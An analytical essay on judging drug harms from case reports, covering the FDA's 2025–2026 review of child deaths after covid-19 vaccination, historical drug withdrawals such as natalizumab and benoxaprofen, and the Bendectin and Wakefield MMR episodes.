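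In the summer of 2025 Tracy Beth Høeg, a senior adviser at the FDA, examined VAERS reports of children who had died after covid-19 vaccination and concluded that the vaccine had caused some of the deaths. Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, asked career staff for a fuller review. On 28 November he wrote in an email to the centre's employees that at least 10 children had died "after and because of" vaccination (Prasad, 2025, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*).

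He based the figure on the staff's first grading of 96 reported deaths, and counted every death graded certain, probable or possible as related to the vaccine. He thought the real number was higher, because some deaths go unreported and because reviewers tended not to blame the vaccine in unclear cases. He also wrote that vaccine regulation might have harmed more children than it saved, but he acknowledged that nobody knew whether the vaccines had saved children's lives on balance.

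Prasad gave no details of the cases, according to CBS News' *FDA official, without providing data, claims link between COVID-19 vaccines and pediatric deaths*. Within a week, 12 former FDA commissioners and some current staff had criticised the memorandum, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty Among Parents* (2025). The FDA promised to publish the analysis by the end of 2025 but did not, as BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* (2026) reports, so the critics could not check the cases.

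Johnson published the review, dated 5 December, with his letter in May 2026. FDA staff had searched VAERS for every American under 18 who died after a covid-19 vaccine. Medical officers read each file, including any autopsy report, then discussed it as a group and agreed on a grade under the WHO-UMC system, with advice from a paediatric cardiologist. Staff finished a similar review of young adults in February 2026, and MeteoWeb's *Nuovi documenti interni della FDA sui decessi successivi ai vaccini anti-Covid* (2026) reports the grades.

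| Grade | Children under 18 | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 |
| Probable | 2 | 0 |
| Possible | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely | 62 | 54 |
| Unassessable | 27 | 31 |
| All deaths | 96 | 88 |

The seven children graded probable or possible were five boys and two girls aged seven to 16. All had received Pfizer's vaccine, and all had an autopsy. Symptoms began one to 15 days after the dose, with a median of three days. Five of the seven had myocarditis.

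### What the grades can support

The absence of any certain case is weaker evidence against Prasad's claim than BioSpace suggested when it called it a stark contradiction. To rate a case certain under the WHO-UMC system, an assessor normally looks at what happened when the patient stopped the drug, and a child who has died cannot recover. The reviewers noted that such assessments rarely end in a certain grade. *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Prasad has since called the standard unattainable. One would therefore expect no certain cases whether the vaccine killed several children or none.

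A grade of "possible" does not support Prasad either, because another explanation may be equally likely. The reviewers warned that readers might take "possible" to mean "related". Prasad had counted it as related a week earlier.

As a rough calculation for the seven cases together, suppose that each of the five deaths graded possible had a 50% chance of being due to the vaccine, and each of the two graded probable an 80% chance. These percentages are only for illustration, since the reviewers said that the grades cannot be turned into probabilities. The expected number of deaths due to the vaccine would be 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8, or about four. If the seven judgements were independent, the chance that the vaccine caused none of the deaths would be 1 in 800, so one could be nearly sure that it had killed at least one child without being sure that it had killed any particular child. But the judgements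 were not independent, because the same people made them and the same doubt about a common virus affected several.

That virus, parvovirus B19, complicated three of the seven cases. One was a 16-year-old boy who felt ill for two days after his second dose, seemed to recover, and was found dead in bed on the fourth day. The autopsy report attributed his death to heart damage following the vaccine. CDC pathologists found acute myocarditis and traces of parvovirus, which can cause myocarditis but often remains in the heart without causing harm. The boy also had an artery that ran partly through the heart muscle, a variation that doctors have linked to sudden death. The pathologists who published his case thought the virus was incidental, but other specialists replied that its contribution could not be ruled out. FDA staff classed the death as possibly caused by the vaccine.

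The traces of virus would count as evidence only if they were more common in children who died of myocarditis than in children who died of something else. To use the finding on either side of the argument, an assessor would need to know how often such traces appear in the hearts of teenagers killed in road accidents.

### From ten to seven

Johnson's letter of June 2026 shows that FDA staff first graded ten child deaths as probably or possibly caused by vaccination, and had cut the list to seven by 5 December. Hart's *Two Girls Dropped From FDA's Death Count, and 600 Deaths "Never Investigated"*, from an advocacy newsletter hostile to the agency, traces the changes through released emails. Staff regraded the death of a 15-year-old who drowned as unlikely after the cardiologist pointed to an inherited heart condition. They regraded an eight-year-old girl's death as unassessable because they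 could not get her autopsy report and she died more than 28 days after her dose. Both decisions look reasonable.

The third is harder to defend. A 12-year-old girl died four days after her second dose, and her autopsy found myocarditis. Her death certificate was later amended to add parvovirus infection, which an FDA specialist considered of uncertain significance. After long disagreement, the reviewers moved her from possible to unassessable, yet they left the 16-year-old boy, whose heart also contained parvovirus, at possible. There may be a good medical reason for treating them differently. Mouton and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among experienced raters in Cape Town, and here the outcome determined whether a child was counted in a politically contentious total.

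*FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths*, from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, reported that FDA staff had already examined the deaths and concluded that the vaccine was not responsible. But by the staff's own account, they had read the reports as they came in and had not usually graded how likely it was that the vaccine caused an individual death.

### How many deaths would chance produce?

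The review makes no observed-to-expected comparison because the FDA had no reliable count of the doses children had received. It cites a background rate for sudden cardiac death in people under 35 of 0.3 to 3.6 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, 0.6 to 7 such deaths would occur by coincidence within a week of 10 million doses. Seven deaths from heart trouble after tens of millions of doses would not be surprising.

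The evidence against coincidence is that pathologists found inflammation in the children's hearts, and other studies have proved that the vaccine can cause such inflammation. Without that proof, the seven deaths would have been very weak evidence, because an ordinary virus could also have caused them.

Prasad's claim that the total must be an underestimate has some basis, since doctors under-report most reactions. But the emergency authorisations required anyone giving the vaccines to report every later death, whatever they thought the cause was, so deaths were probably reported more fully than milder events. Some deaths could still have been missed, because a pharmacist who gave a dose may never learn that the child died.

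*Manufacturing a scandal*, by the physician Jake Scott for CIDRAP, is the fullest reply to the memorandum. It cites an American study of 333 young patients with myocarditis after vaccination, none of whom died of heart disease or needed a transplant. South Korea had 184 confirmed cases of heart inflammation among 3.7 million vaccinated adolescents, with no deaths. In France, none of 558 patients with myocarditis after vaccination died in hospital, and 0.2% died over the next 18 months, compared with 1.3% of patients whose myocarditis followed covid-19.

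These studies are good evidence that diagnosed myocarditis after vaccination is rarely fatal. By the rule of three, the American figures imply a death rate below about 1% among such patients. The studies are less informative about the disputed cases, because a teenager who dies in bed before anyone suspects myocarditis will not be in a study of hospital patients. Scott accepted that fatal cases occur but are rare. He objected to the memorandum's count and accusations, but supported the staff's main recommendation to add fatal myocarditis to the labels.

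### The label and the adult deaths

Staff considered the five myocarditis deaths to be new safety information about all mRNA covid-19 vaccines. New safety information is a legal category that can lead to a label change. Staff made no claim about how often such deaths occur. Like the PML warning for Abecma, a label change would have alerted doctors to a risk without requiring proof in any single case.

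By December 2025, the staff and Prasad agreed that the label should mention deaths, and Scott later took the same view. Prasad also wanted a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind. According to Hart, on 12 December officials postponed discussion of the label until staff had reviewed some 600 reported deaths in people aged 18 to 40. Three days later, the FDA commissioner said the agency had no plans for a boxed warning. In June, Johnson was still asking whether officials had ever held the meeting at which staff had planned to present their proposal.

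The review that followed covered only some young adults and mistakenly left out 24-year-olds. Its three possible cases were women aged 19, 20 and 21 who developed symptoms about two weeks after a second dose. Two died of myocarditis, and the third died of organ failure after heart failure, with possible signs of myocarditis. According to Stieber, reviewers rated the cases possible rather than probable because a viral infection could also explain the deaths. An FDA safety officer later acknowledged in an email that others might grade the cases differently, as quoted in *Senator Johnson Demands Probe of FDA's David Kaslow* (2026), an article in The DisInformation Chronicle, another newsletter critical of the agency.

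Johnson released the young-adult review in November 2026, several months after Prasad had left the FDA. By then, the agency had not published a review of the reported deaths among people aged 25 to 40. Johnson had given the health department until 11 December to hand over its records.

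## How often have drugs been withdrawn on case reports alone?

For most of the past 70 years, case reports were usually the best evidence regulators had when they withdrew a drug. One might expect regulators to demand better evidence for a withdrawal than for a warning, because a withdrawal takes the drug away from every patient, including those it helps.

### Counting the withdrawals

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, WHO lists and reference books for prescription drugs that any country had withdrawn because of a suspected harm. For each of the 462 drugs, they recorded the best evidence available before the year of the first withdrawal. For 330 drugs (71%), that evidence was case reports. For another 49, the decision was based on animal studies.

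The 71% is probably a little too high, because the category that Onakpoya and colleagues labelled "case reports" also includes case-control studies, such as Weicker's study of thalidomide. The share also fell over time, from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the last figure is only nine of 26 drugs.

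Surveys of shorter periods come closer to showing how often regulators had only case reports. *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018) examines 18 drugs that European regulators withdrew or suspended between July 2012 and the end of 2016, and summarises earlier surveys, including one of French withdrawals. *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market* (2014) covers the preceding decade.

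| Place and period | Drugs | Case reports cited | Case reports alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, 1999–2001 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| France, 1998–2004 | 21 | not given | 12 |
| EU, 2002–2011 | 19 | 18 | at most 7 |
| EU, July 2012–2016 | 18 | 17 | 1 |

At most seven of the 19 withdrawals from 2002–2011 were based on case reports alone. Formal studies supported the other 12, and some of the seven may also have had laboratory evidence.

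The only drug in the last row was a codeine cough medicine, which left the German market after medication errors led to deaths. Doctors had known for generations that too much codeine can kill, so the reports did not have to establish a new harm. None of the 18 European decisions relied on case reports alone to show that a drug could cause a harm nobody had suspected.

But the change since the 1990s may be smaller than the table suggests. Besides the studies regulators cited, Lane and colleagues counted others they found in journals, including some published up to a year after the decision. They counted animal evidence for 13 decisions, for example, but regulators had cited it in only seven. A trial could also count as supporting evidence because it cast doubt on the drug's benefit. And half of the 18 drugs had been on sale for more than 36 years, so researchers had had plenty of time to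 study them.

Observational studies, which compare users with non-users without assigning treatment, seem to have become more common as evidence for withdrawing drugs. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, they supported 17% of European withdrawals in 1999–2001, 26% in 2002–2011 and 80% in 2012–2016. But these percentages come from few withdrawals, and match 1 of 6, 5 of 19 and 8 of 10.

### Were the decisions right?

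None of these counts shows whether the drugs caused the harms. Once a drug has left the market, no new patients take it, so doctors have little chance to discover that the withdrawal was a mistake. Countries also reached different decisions. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Some of these may have been sold in few other countries, but many regulators must have seen the same published reports and kept the drug on the market.

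Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, assessed whether 83 such decisions were justified. They asked whether doctors could have identified the patients at risk, monitored them or prevented the harm, and whether the benefits outweighed the harms. They judged 80 of the 83 withdrawals justified. The number of deaths reported before the first withdrawal ranged from one to 1,300, with a median of nine.

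This method assumes that the drug caused the deaths, so it can show that withdrawal was a reasonable response to a real harm, but not that the harm was real. The later studies are more informative. They examined the link for 57 of the 83 drugs and found an association for 52. That is a good record, although the other 26 drugs had no such study, and researchers may have been more likely to study harms they already believed in.

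### Natalizumab, withdrawn and returned

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerves. The drug stops white blood cells from passing from the blood into the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004, based on one-year results from two trials. In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew it because patients in trials had developed PML, the brain infection that later led to the CAR-T warnings.

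Two of the patients had multiple sclerosis and the third had Crohn's disease, which inflames the bowel. Two of the three died. Accounts differ on how many cases prompted the withdrawal. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* mentions the two multiple sclerosis patients, while *Toxicities of Immunosuppressive Treatment of Autoimmune Neurologic Diseases* adds the third. Doctors found his case when they reviewed other treated patients. His own doctors had attributed his death to a brain tumour.

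Three cases were persuasive because PML is so rare. Doctors had seen it in people with HIV and in patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, but nobody had reported it in multiple sclerosis. Even on the generous assumption that one in 100,000 patients would get it each year without natalizumab, we would expect only about 0.05 cases among 3,100 patients treated for 18 months, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 60,000. The drug's action also provided an explanation, since it keeps white blood cells out of the brain, where they would otherwise control the JC virus.

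All three patients had taken other drugs that might have caused or contributed to their PML. The two with multiple sclerosis were also taking interferon beta, and the man with Crohn's disease had earlier taken drugs that suppress immunity. Interferon alone was an unlikely cause, because many people with multiple sclerosis had taken it without getting PML. But it was unclear from these cases whether natalizumab was dangerous by itself or only in combination with other drugs.

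Dechallenge, or stopping a drug to see whether the patient improves, would have been misleading here. Three months after the surviving patient stopped natalizumab, he developed signs of inflammation as his immune system recovered. He improved two months later, after further treatment. A doctor could have taken the early course as evidence that natalizumab had not caused his illness.

Investigators then invited the 3,417 patients who had recently taken natalizumab in trials to come for examination, and about 3,100 did. An expert panel reviewed suspicious findings from brain scans and other tests and confirmed no new cases. The search supplied the missing denominator. The three known cases in about 3,100 patients give a risk of 1 in 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. *Natalizumab and progressive multifocal leucoencephalopathy* (Berger, 2006) gave the same estimate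 as the likely maximum.

California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reports that the FDA's advisers voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring natalizumab back, and that it was about twice as effective as other drugs at preventing relapses. The FDA agreed in June, and FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency expected further deaths. The FDA accepted that natalizumab could cause PML but decided that some patients should still be able to choose it.

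According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, one condition was that patients take the drug by itself, because the agency didn't know how other immune drugs affected the risk. The drug was meant for patients who could not tolerate other treatments or had not responded to them. Doctors and patients also had to enrol in a programme that explained the danger.

Two of the early beliefs proved wrong. In 2008 doctors found PML in patients with multiple sclerosis who had taken natalizumab alone, so PML could occur without interferon. The risk was also higher than estimated from the trials, at about 4 per 1,000 treated patients. This was probably in part because the risk rises after two years of treatment, and the trial patients had taken the drug for about 18 months on average.

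But doctors also learned to predict who was at greater risk. A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus shows whether a patient has been infected with it. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* gives an estimated risk of 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For patients with the antibodies, the risk over six years is 17 per 1,000, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress immunity. Because 8.5 to 10.3% of treated patients acquire the antibodies each year, *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* recommends repeating the test every six months.

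Researchers identified these risk factors by following patients after the drug returned. If the withdrawal had been permanent, they would have had only three cases to study, too few to separate the effects of the virus, earlier drugs and length of treatment.

### Benoxaprofen and the warning about dose

Eli Lilly's British subsidiary, Dista, launched the anti-inflammatory arthritis drug benoxaprofen as Opren in 1980, and about 500,000 people in Britain took it within two years. Its selling point was that patients needed only one dose a day, because it stayed in the body for so long. The philosopher Christopher Blunt argues in *The Avoidable Scandal* that how long it stayed in the body should have warned regulators of the danger to elderly patients before anyone died.

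The early estimate of how long the drug lasted came from 17 healthy men aged 21 to 55. Its half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of a dose, was 30 to 35 hours. In 1981 researchers reported a mean of 111 hours in elderly women on the standard daily dose of 600 mg. For a drug taken every T hours with a half-life of h hours, the amount in the body eventually levels off, just after each dose, at

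dose ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

A patient taking 600 mg a day would end up with about 1,500 mg in the body if the drug's half-life were 33 hours, as in the young men, and about 4,300 mg if it were 111 hours. Elderly women on half the dose had a half-life of 86 hours, so they would have about 1,700 mg, close to the level in the young men.

Dista sent the results to the Committee on Safety of Medicines in October 1981 and asked it to recommend halving the dose for the elderly. The committee refused in November because the findings conflicted with earlier ones. A health minister later explained that patients in Basingstoke had seemed to retain the drug longer than patients in Indianapolis, who differed from them most obviously in age.

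By February 1982 the committee had 24 reports of liver disorders, including two deaths. In March Hugh Taggart, a doctor in Belfast, sent it reports of five women aged 80 to 86 who had developed jaundice and died after three to seven months on benoxaprofen. It was the only drug all five had taken, and the autopsies ruled out hepatitis and blocked bile ducts. In April Scottish doctors reported three more cases of jaundice, one fatal, in *The Lancet*. The committee added jaundice to the label in May, after Taggart's report appeared in the *British Medical Journal*, and recommended the lower dose in June. On 4 August it suspended the drug, by then linked to 61 deaths and over 3,500 adverse reactions in Britain.

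Lilly's officials said that the patients had other illnesses and took other drugs, and that none of some 2,200 people in American trials had developed jaundice. The company later admitted to five cases. Even if there had been none, by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 730, or nearly 700 cases among 500,000 users. Most people in the trials were also younger and healthier than those who died.

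Blunt blames the usual evidence hierarchies, which rank laboratory studies as low as case reports. He argues that the trials compared pain relief and could not show which patients would accumulate the drug. The blood measurements predicted trouble in elderly patients, and deaths then occurred among them. Neither the measurements nor the deaths were conclusive alone, but each made the other much more convincing.

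His further claim, that a lower dose would probably have saved the drug, has weaker support. As the minister said in the committee's defence, the blood studies measured how much benoxaprofen people retained and did not look for liver damage. Nobody tested whether elderly patients on 300 mg escaped jaundice. Still, the committee didn't need that proof to halve the dose, because patients would have lost little from the change.

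The committee took about six months from the first reported deaths to suspend the drug. This was quick compared with the surveys, in which the median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was three years for drugs launched after 1960. The eight-month delay between Dista's request and the new advice on dose was worse.

### Zicam and the investors

A company may have to disclose case reports even when they can't establish a cause. The American company Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy, without prescription. Its nasal gel contained zinc, and some users said it had destroyed their sense of smell. At a medical meeting in 2003, researchers described a man who felt severe burning in his nose after using the gel and immediately lost his sense of smell. They had ten other patients with similar symptoms.

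Colds are a common cause of smell loss, and nearly everyone who used Zicam had a cold, so some users would have lost their sense of smell even if the gel was harmless. The immediate burning was better evidence than the number of cases, because a cold does not usually cause smell loss within moments of a spray.

Investors sued Matrixx for predicting strong growth without mentioning the reports. The company replied that investors did not need to know about the reports because they were not statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It observed that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might do the same. The existence of reports alone would not be enough, and they would matter only if their source, content and context meant that they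 would have significantly altered the information available to that investor.

The Court did not decide whether Zicam caused loss of smell. The case was about disclosure to investors, and it was at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Someone suing over a lost sense of smell would have had to prove causation, but investors only had to show that the reports mattered to the company's value. The reports could matter even if the gel was harmless, because lawsuits and bad publicity reduce sales.

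The FDA had already warned people in June 2009 to stop using the nasal products, after receiving more than 130 reports of smell loss. If the warning was a mistake, users lost only a remedy for an illness that goes away by itself.

### Two deaths after Elevidys

Patients had much more to lose from a decision about Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease destroys muscle, mostly in boys, and usually kills in early adulthood. The therapy uses a modified virus to carry a shortened version of the missing gene into the muscles. In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment.

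More than 800 patients had received the therapy. About 2,000 Americans, or six per million, develop acute liver failure each year. At that rate, the expected number of cases among 800 people in three months is about 0.001, and the chance of two or more is less than one in a million. Doctors also knew that this kind of gene therapy could injure the liver. The first boy had a recent viral infection that may have contributed, but coincidence was a very poor explanation for both deaths.

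Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for patients who couldn't walk. In July it disclosed the death of a man in a trial of another of its gene therapies, which used the same type of virus, and the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed a few days later. Within a week, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, the FDA allowed shipments to resume for boys who could walk. In November the FDA restricted the therapy to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure.

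The distinction between boys who can walk and boys who use wheelchairs was based on only two deaths, though there was a plausible reason for it. Doctors set the dose by weight, and older boys who use wheelchairs usually weigh more, so they receive more virus. But the deaths could not show that the treatment is safe for boys who can walk.

The benefit was uncertain too. Elevidys had missed the main goal of its largest trial, which tested whether treated boys moved better than boys on placebo. Natalizumab's benefit was well established when the FDA brought it back, so the agency's advisers could weigh a known benefit against the deaths. With Elevidys, the FDA had strong evidence of a rare fatal harm and weak evidence of benefit in a disease with few other treatments.

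### The cost of acting early

If a drug has a good substitute, patients lose little when regulators withdraw it by mistake. Other beta-blockers could replace practolol for most patients, and benoxaprofen relieved arthritis about as well as aspirin or ibuprofen. Three deaths might therefore justify withdrawing a drug that has good substitutes but only adding a warning to one that doesn't, even if the evidence of causation is equally strong.

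Estimates of the benefits of withdrawals tend to leave out this loss. *Impact of Medicines Withdrawals and Revocations on Morbidity* describes a model of six European decisions that multiplies the number of people taking each drug in a year by their risk of the adverse reaction. If the risk estimate is right, the result is the number of reactions prevented. Judging a decision would also require subtracting the reactions to whatever patients took instead and counting the patients whose disease got worse.

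Delaying a withdrawal can also cause harm, and the harm grows with the number of users. If a drug kills one user in 10,000 and 50,000 people start taking it each month, about 30 people will die if a regulator waits six months for a study. If the chance that the drug is responsible is only one in three, the expected number of deaths from the drug is still ten.

Suspending a drug can limit both losses, because it protects patients while investigators look for more cases, as they did with natalizumab. But a suspended drug may never come back. Lilly withdrew benoxaprofen worldwide on the day it was suspended. Of the 83 drugs withdrawn over deaths, only four returned to the countries that first withdrew them. One was alosetron, a bowel drug that can cut off the bowel's blood supply, and it returned for use only in women. Another was L-tryptophan, and doctors have since attributed one more death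 to it.

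## How often have case reports been wrong, and what separated them from the sound ones?

Drug withdrawals are weak evidence of how often the case reports behind them were right. Two surveys instead each took the new suspicions of drug harm that a few medical journals had published in a single year and looked for what had become of them.

### The suspicions of 1963

Venning found 52 first reports of suspected reactions in his four journals from 1963, the year before Britain's Yellow Card scheme began. Five were planned studies, which left 47 anecdotes. He accepted 14 of these because the reaction began immediately after a dose, occurred where the drug was applied, or was a known reaction to the same drug in a new form. He accepted another 14 because the reaction had returned when the drug was given again, because the drug's known effects made it likely, or, in one instance, because a rare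 event had happened repeatedly. In that instance, five patients had developed Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline. Both the syndrome and the use of degraded tetracycline are unusual, so he thought five patients with both left no reasonable doubt.

He judged that the other 19 had needed checking. Eighteen years later he searched textbooks, two databases and the government's files, and found that seven had become generally accepted and 12 had not.

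In this survey, 35 of the 47 anecdotes (74%) were apparently right, but Venning had accepted 28 of the 35 on the strength of the original reports. Of the 19 he judged by later evidence, only 37% were confirmed, and he warned that at worst about two-thirds of such reports were false alarms. Defenders of case reports have cited the survey as proof that such reports are accurate.

Of the 12 unconfirmed suspicions, eight concerned rare conditions, seven of them blood disorders, and each was based on a single patient. No further cases had appeared in print, so each report was either a false alarm or a true reaction too rare to have been published again. The other four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss on the contraceptive pill and cancer on hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure. Doctors had published more cases of both, but these could not show whether the drugs were the cause,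 because many patients would have had these conditions anyway.

One suspicion about a common illness did turn out to be right. A 1963 letter linked the contraceptive pill to a heart attack. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it was not generally accepted until controlled studies appeared 13 years after the letter. Venning's *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (1983) traced how doctors had verified 18 important reactions. Where formal studies had verified a reaction, they started from people with the disease, as case-control studies do, rather than following users of the drug.

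### The suspicions of 1997

In a second survey, published in 2006, the clinical pharmacologist Yoon Loke and three colleagues, including Aronson, took 63 suspected reactions reported in five journals in 1997. They left out reactions that were already both published and listed in the standard reference books, and searched for follow-up studies up to 2003. Nobody had examined 52 of the 63 (83%) in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

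The reference books had added some of the warnings anyway. The Medicines Compendium had added 15, and the British National Formulary seven. Researchers had confirmed only one of the reactions added to each book.

Loke and his colleagues measured how often researchers follow up case reports, not how often the reports are correct. They concluded that published case reports were of limited value because so few were ever tested, but an untested suspicion could be right or wrong. If all 52 untested suspicions were wrong, as few as three of the 63 might be right, and if all 52 were right, at least 55 would be.

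In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, Russmann (2006) objected that case reports are meant to raise a suspicion with little effort, so they should be judged by whether most important reactions first come to light that way. He accepted that case reports occasionally do more harm than good, and agreed that more of them should lead to formal studies.

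The untested reports may not be a fair sample either, because they could include both the worst reports and the best. Researchers have little reason to study a suspicion that nobody believes, and they may skip one that everyone already accepts because doctors have stopped giving the drug to the patients at risk.

The two surveys can't show whether case reports became less reliable between 1963 and 1997, because they counted different things. Venning accepted convincing reports without further study, while the later survey looked for formal evaluation. He allowed 18 years for confirmation, but the later survey allowed about six, less than half the time that the link between the pill and heart attacks took to gain general acceptance. Regulators also demanded much more testing by 1997, so trials had probably already found the obvious reactions, leaving rarer ones that are harder to check.

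Suspicions drawn from databases have fared no better. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, collected 56 new suspicions about 24 drugs, all from published studies that used software to compare reporting rates. They found no study confirming any of them. One suspicion was miscarriage after antiviral drugs, but a later study of pregnant women found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. Loke and colleagues searched in June 2023, when some of the suspicions were only about two years old. They pointed out that anyone with an online calculator can run hundreds of such comparisons and publish the ones that look significant.

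Neither approach gives the share of case reports that are wrong. But a few claims have been tested thoroughly enough to show why they persuaded people and where they went wrong.

### Bendectin and birth defects

Bendectin was a tablet for nausea in pregnancy, the condition for which McBride had prescribed thalidomide. It combined an antihistamine, doxylamine, with vitamin B6 and, until 1976, a drug against cramps. In 1969 a doctor named Patterson described a baby with limb defects whose mother had taken it. In a second letter, *Congenital deformities associated with Benedectin* (1977), he concluded that the drug might not be safe in pregnancy, according to Brent (1995) in *Bendectin*. Other doctors wrote to journals about similar cases.

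*FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) describes how the memory of thalidomide and DES made these letters alarming. Newspapers took up the story, and law firms advertised that the drug caused birth defects. The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, faced more than 300 lawsuits by the time it withdrew Bendectin in 1983. The company said its reasons were financial. Its insurance premiums had risen to $10 million a year, while the drug brought in about $13 million.

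The letters were weak evidence because so many women took Bendectin, as many as a quarter of pregnant Americans at its peak. Even if the drug was harmless, the mother of a malformed baby had up to a one in four chance of having taken it, so her exposure could raise the odds that the drug was to blame by as little as a factor of four. Brent puts the total at 30 million exposed pregnancies, among which about 10,000 babies would have had limb defects by chance, or about one a day for the 27 years the drug was on sale.

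The defects blamed on Bendectin also had little in common. The plaintiffs attributed cleft palates, club feet, deafness, a vaginal cancer and several hereditary conditions to the drug, and Brent observes that no expert on either side ever identified a Bendectin syndrome. Thalidomide caused a limited set of malformations, and Webb found in Canada that the limb damage usually affected both sides of the body. The two doctors best known for linking thalidomide to birth defects testified as experts in the Bendectin litigation, Lenz for the company and McBride for the plaintiffs. An inquiry later found that McBride had falsified research on another drug.

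Because so many women had taken Bendectin, researchers could study it easily. In one study of 31,564 newborns in northern California, exposed babies were no more likely than others to have a major malformation (odds ratio 1.0, confidence interval 0.8 to 1.4). The investigators also looked at 58 kinds of malformation separately, and three were significantly more common after Bendectin. They said this was just what chance would produce, since 5% of 58 is 2.9. Only half of those chance results should point towards harm, but three is still not surprising. Repeating the comparison was a better safeguard against chance findings. For instance, a 1979 study found an odds ratio of 1.8 for heart defects, but when one of its researchers looked again in 1985, the odds ratio was 1.09.

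McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues (1994), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, pooled 27 studies and found a relative risk of 0.95 for any malformation (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.04). The relative risk for limb defects was 1.11, which was compatible with no effect. If 1.11 were the true figure, there would be about one extra limb defect for every 27,000 exposed babies, and no study could rule out a risk that small.

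Some of these researchers had ties to the company. Brent had testified for it in four lawsuits, and Lamm had given it a sworn statement. But the FDA's advisers had unanimously reached the same view in 1980, and national birth defect rates supported it. If Bendectin had doubled the risk and a quarter of pregnant women had taken it, birth defects should have fallen by about 20% after the withdrawal. Slaughter and colleagues report that birth defects were as common in 1985–1987 as in 1978–1980.

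Meanwhile, hospital admissions for nausea in pregnancy had roughly doubled, from 7 to 15 or 16 per 1,000 live births. The higher rate is an average that starts in 1981, two years before the withdrawal, so the drug's absence can't explain all of the increase, although alarmed women had probably begun to avoid it by 1981. The FDA later approved the same two ingredients under the name Diclegis.

The question is not quite settled. According to *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, a large Quebec study found more malformations after the two-ingredient combination, but a pooled analysis published soon afterwards found no increase. *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer* reports that adults whose mothers took the old three-ingredient version had three times the usual rate of bowel cancer. That harm is different from the one in the lawsuits and needs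 separate confirmation.

In one of the lawsuits, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the families of two children with birth defects relied on experts who cited animal experiments, laboratory tests and their own reanalysis of published studies. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges must check that scientific testimony is valid and relevant before a jury hears it. Until then, many courts had asked only whether scientists generally accepted the method. The justices did not decide whether Bendectin caused birth defects. An appeal court reconsidered the case in 1995 and found for the company, partly because the families could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

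### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the surgeon Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues about 12 children seen at the Royal Free Hospital in London. The children had bowel complaints and had lost skills such as speech, and most reportedly had autism. The parents of eight linked the change to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In those eight, the first symptoms reportedly appeared within 14 days of the vaccine, and after 6.3 days on average. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference he called for single vaccines instead.

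The paper seemed to describe a new pattern, a bowel disease together with a loss of skills, and the timing looked close. But children receive their first dose early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose that 600,000 children a year have the vaccine and that the parents of one in 1,000 first notice autism during the following year. Then

600,000 × 1/1,000 × 14/365 ≈ 23

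children a year will show their first signs within 14 days of the dose by coincidence. After ten years of vaccination, Britain would have had some 230 such children, and a clinic that attracted their parents could easily have found eight.

The clinic had attracted these children. The paper said they had been referred one after another in the ordinary way, which would mean the clinic had found the pattern without looking for it. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found in 2010 that this was false. Campaigners against the vaccine had sent some of the families, and a solicitor preparing a claim against the manufacturers had paid for some of Wakefield's work. The children's shared exposure was therefore no evidence about the cause, as with spontaneous reports.

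The case histories were wrong too. The journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's records and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2011. The paper described all 12 children as developing normally before the vaccine, but the records of five showed earlier concerns. It reported regressive autism in nine children, three of whom had no autism diagnosis. Some children's symptoms had begun months after the dose, not days. *The Lancet* had retracted the paper in 2010.

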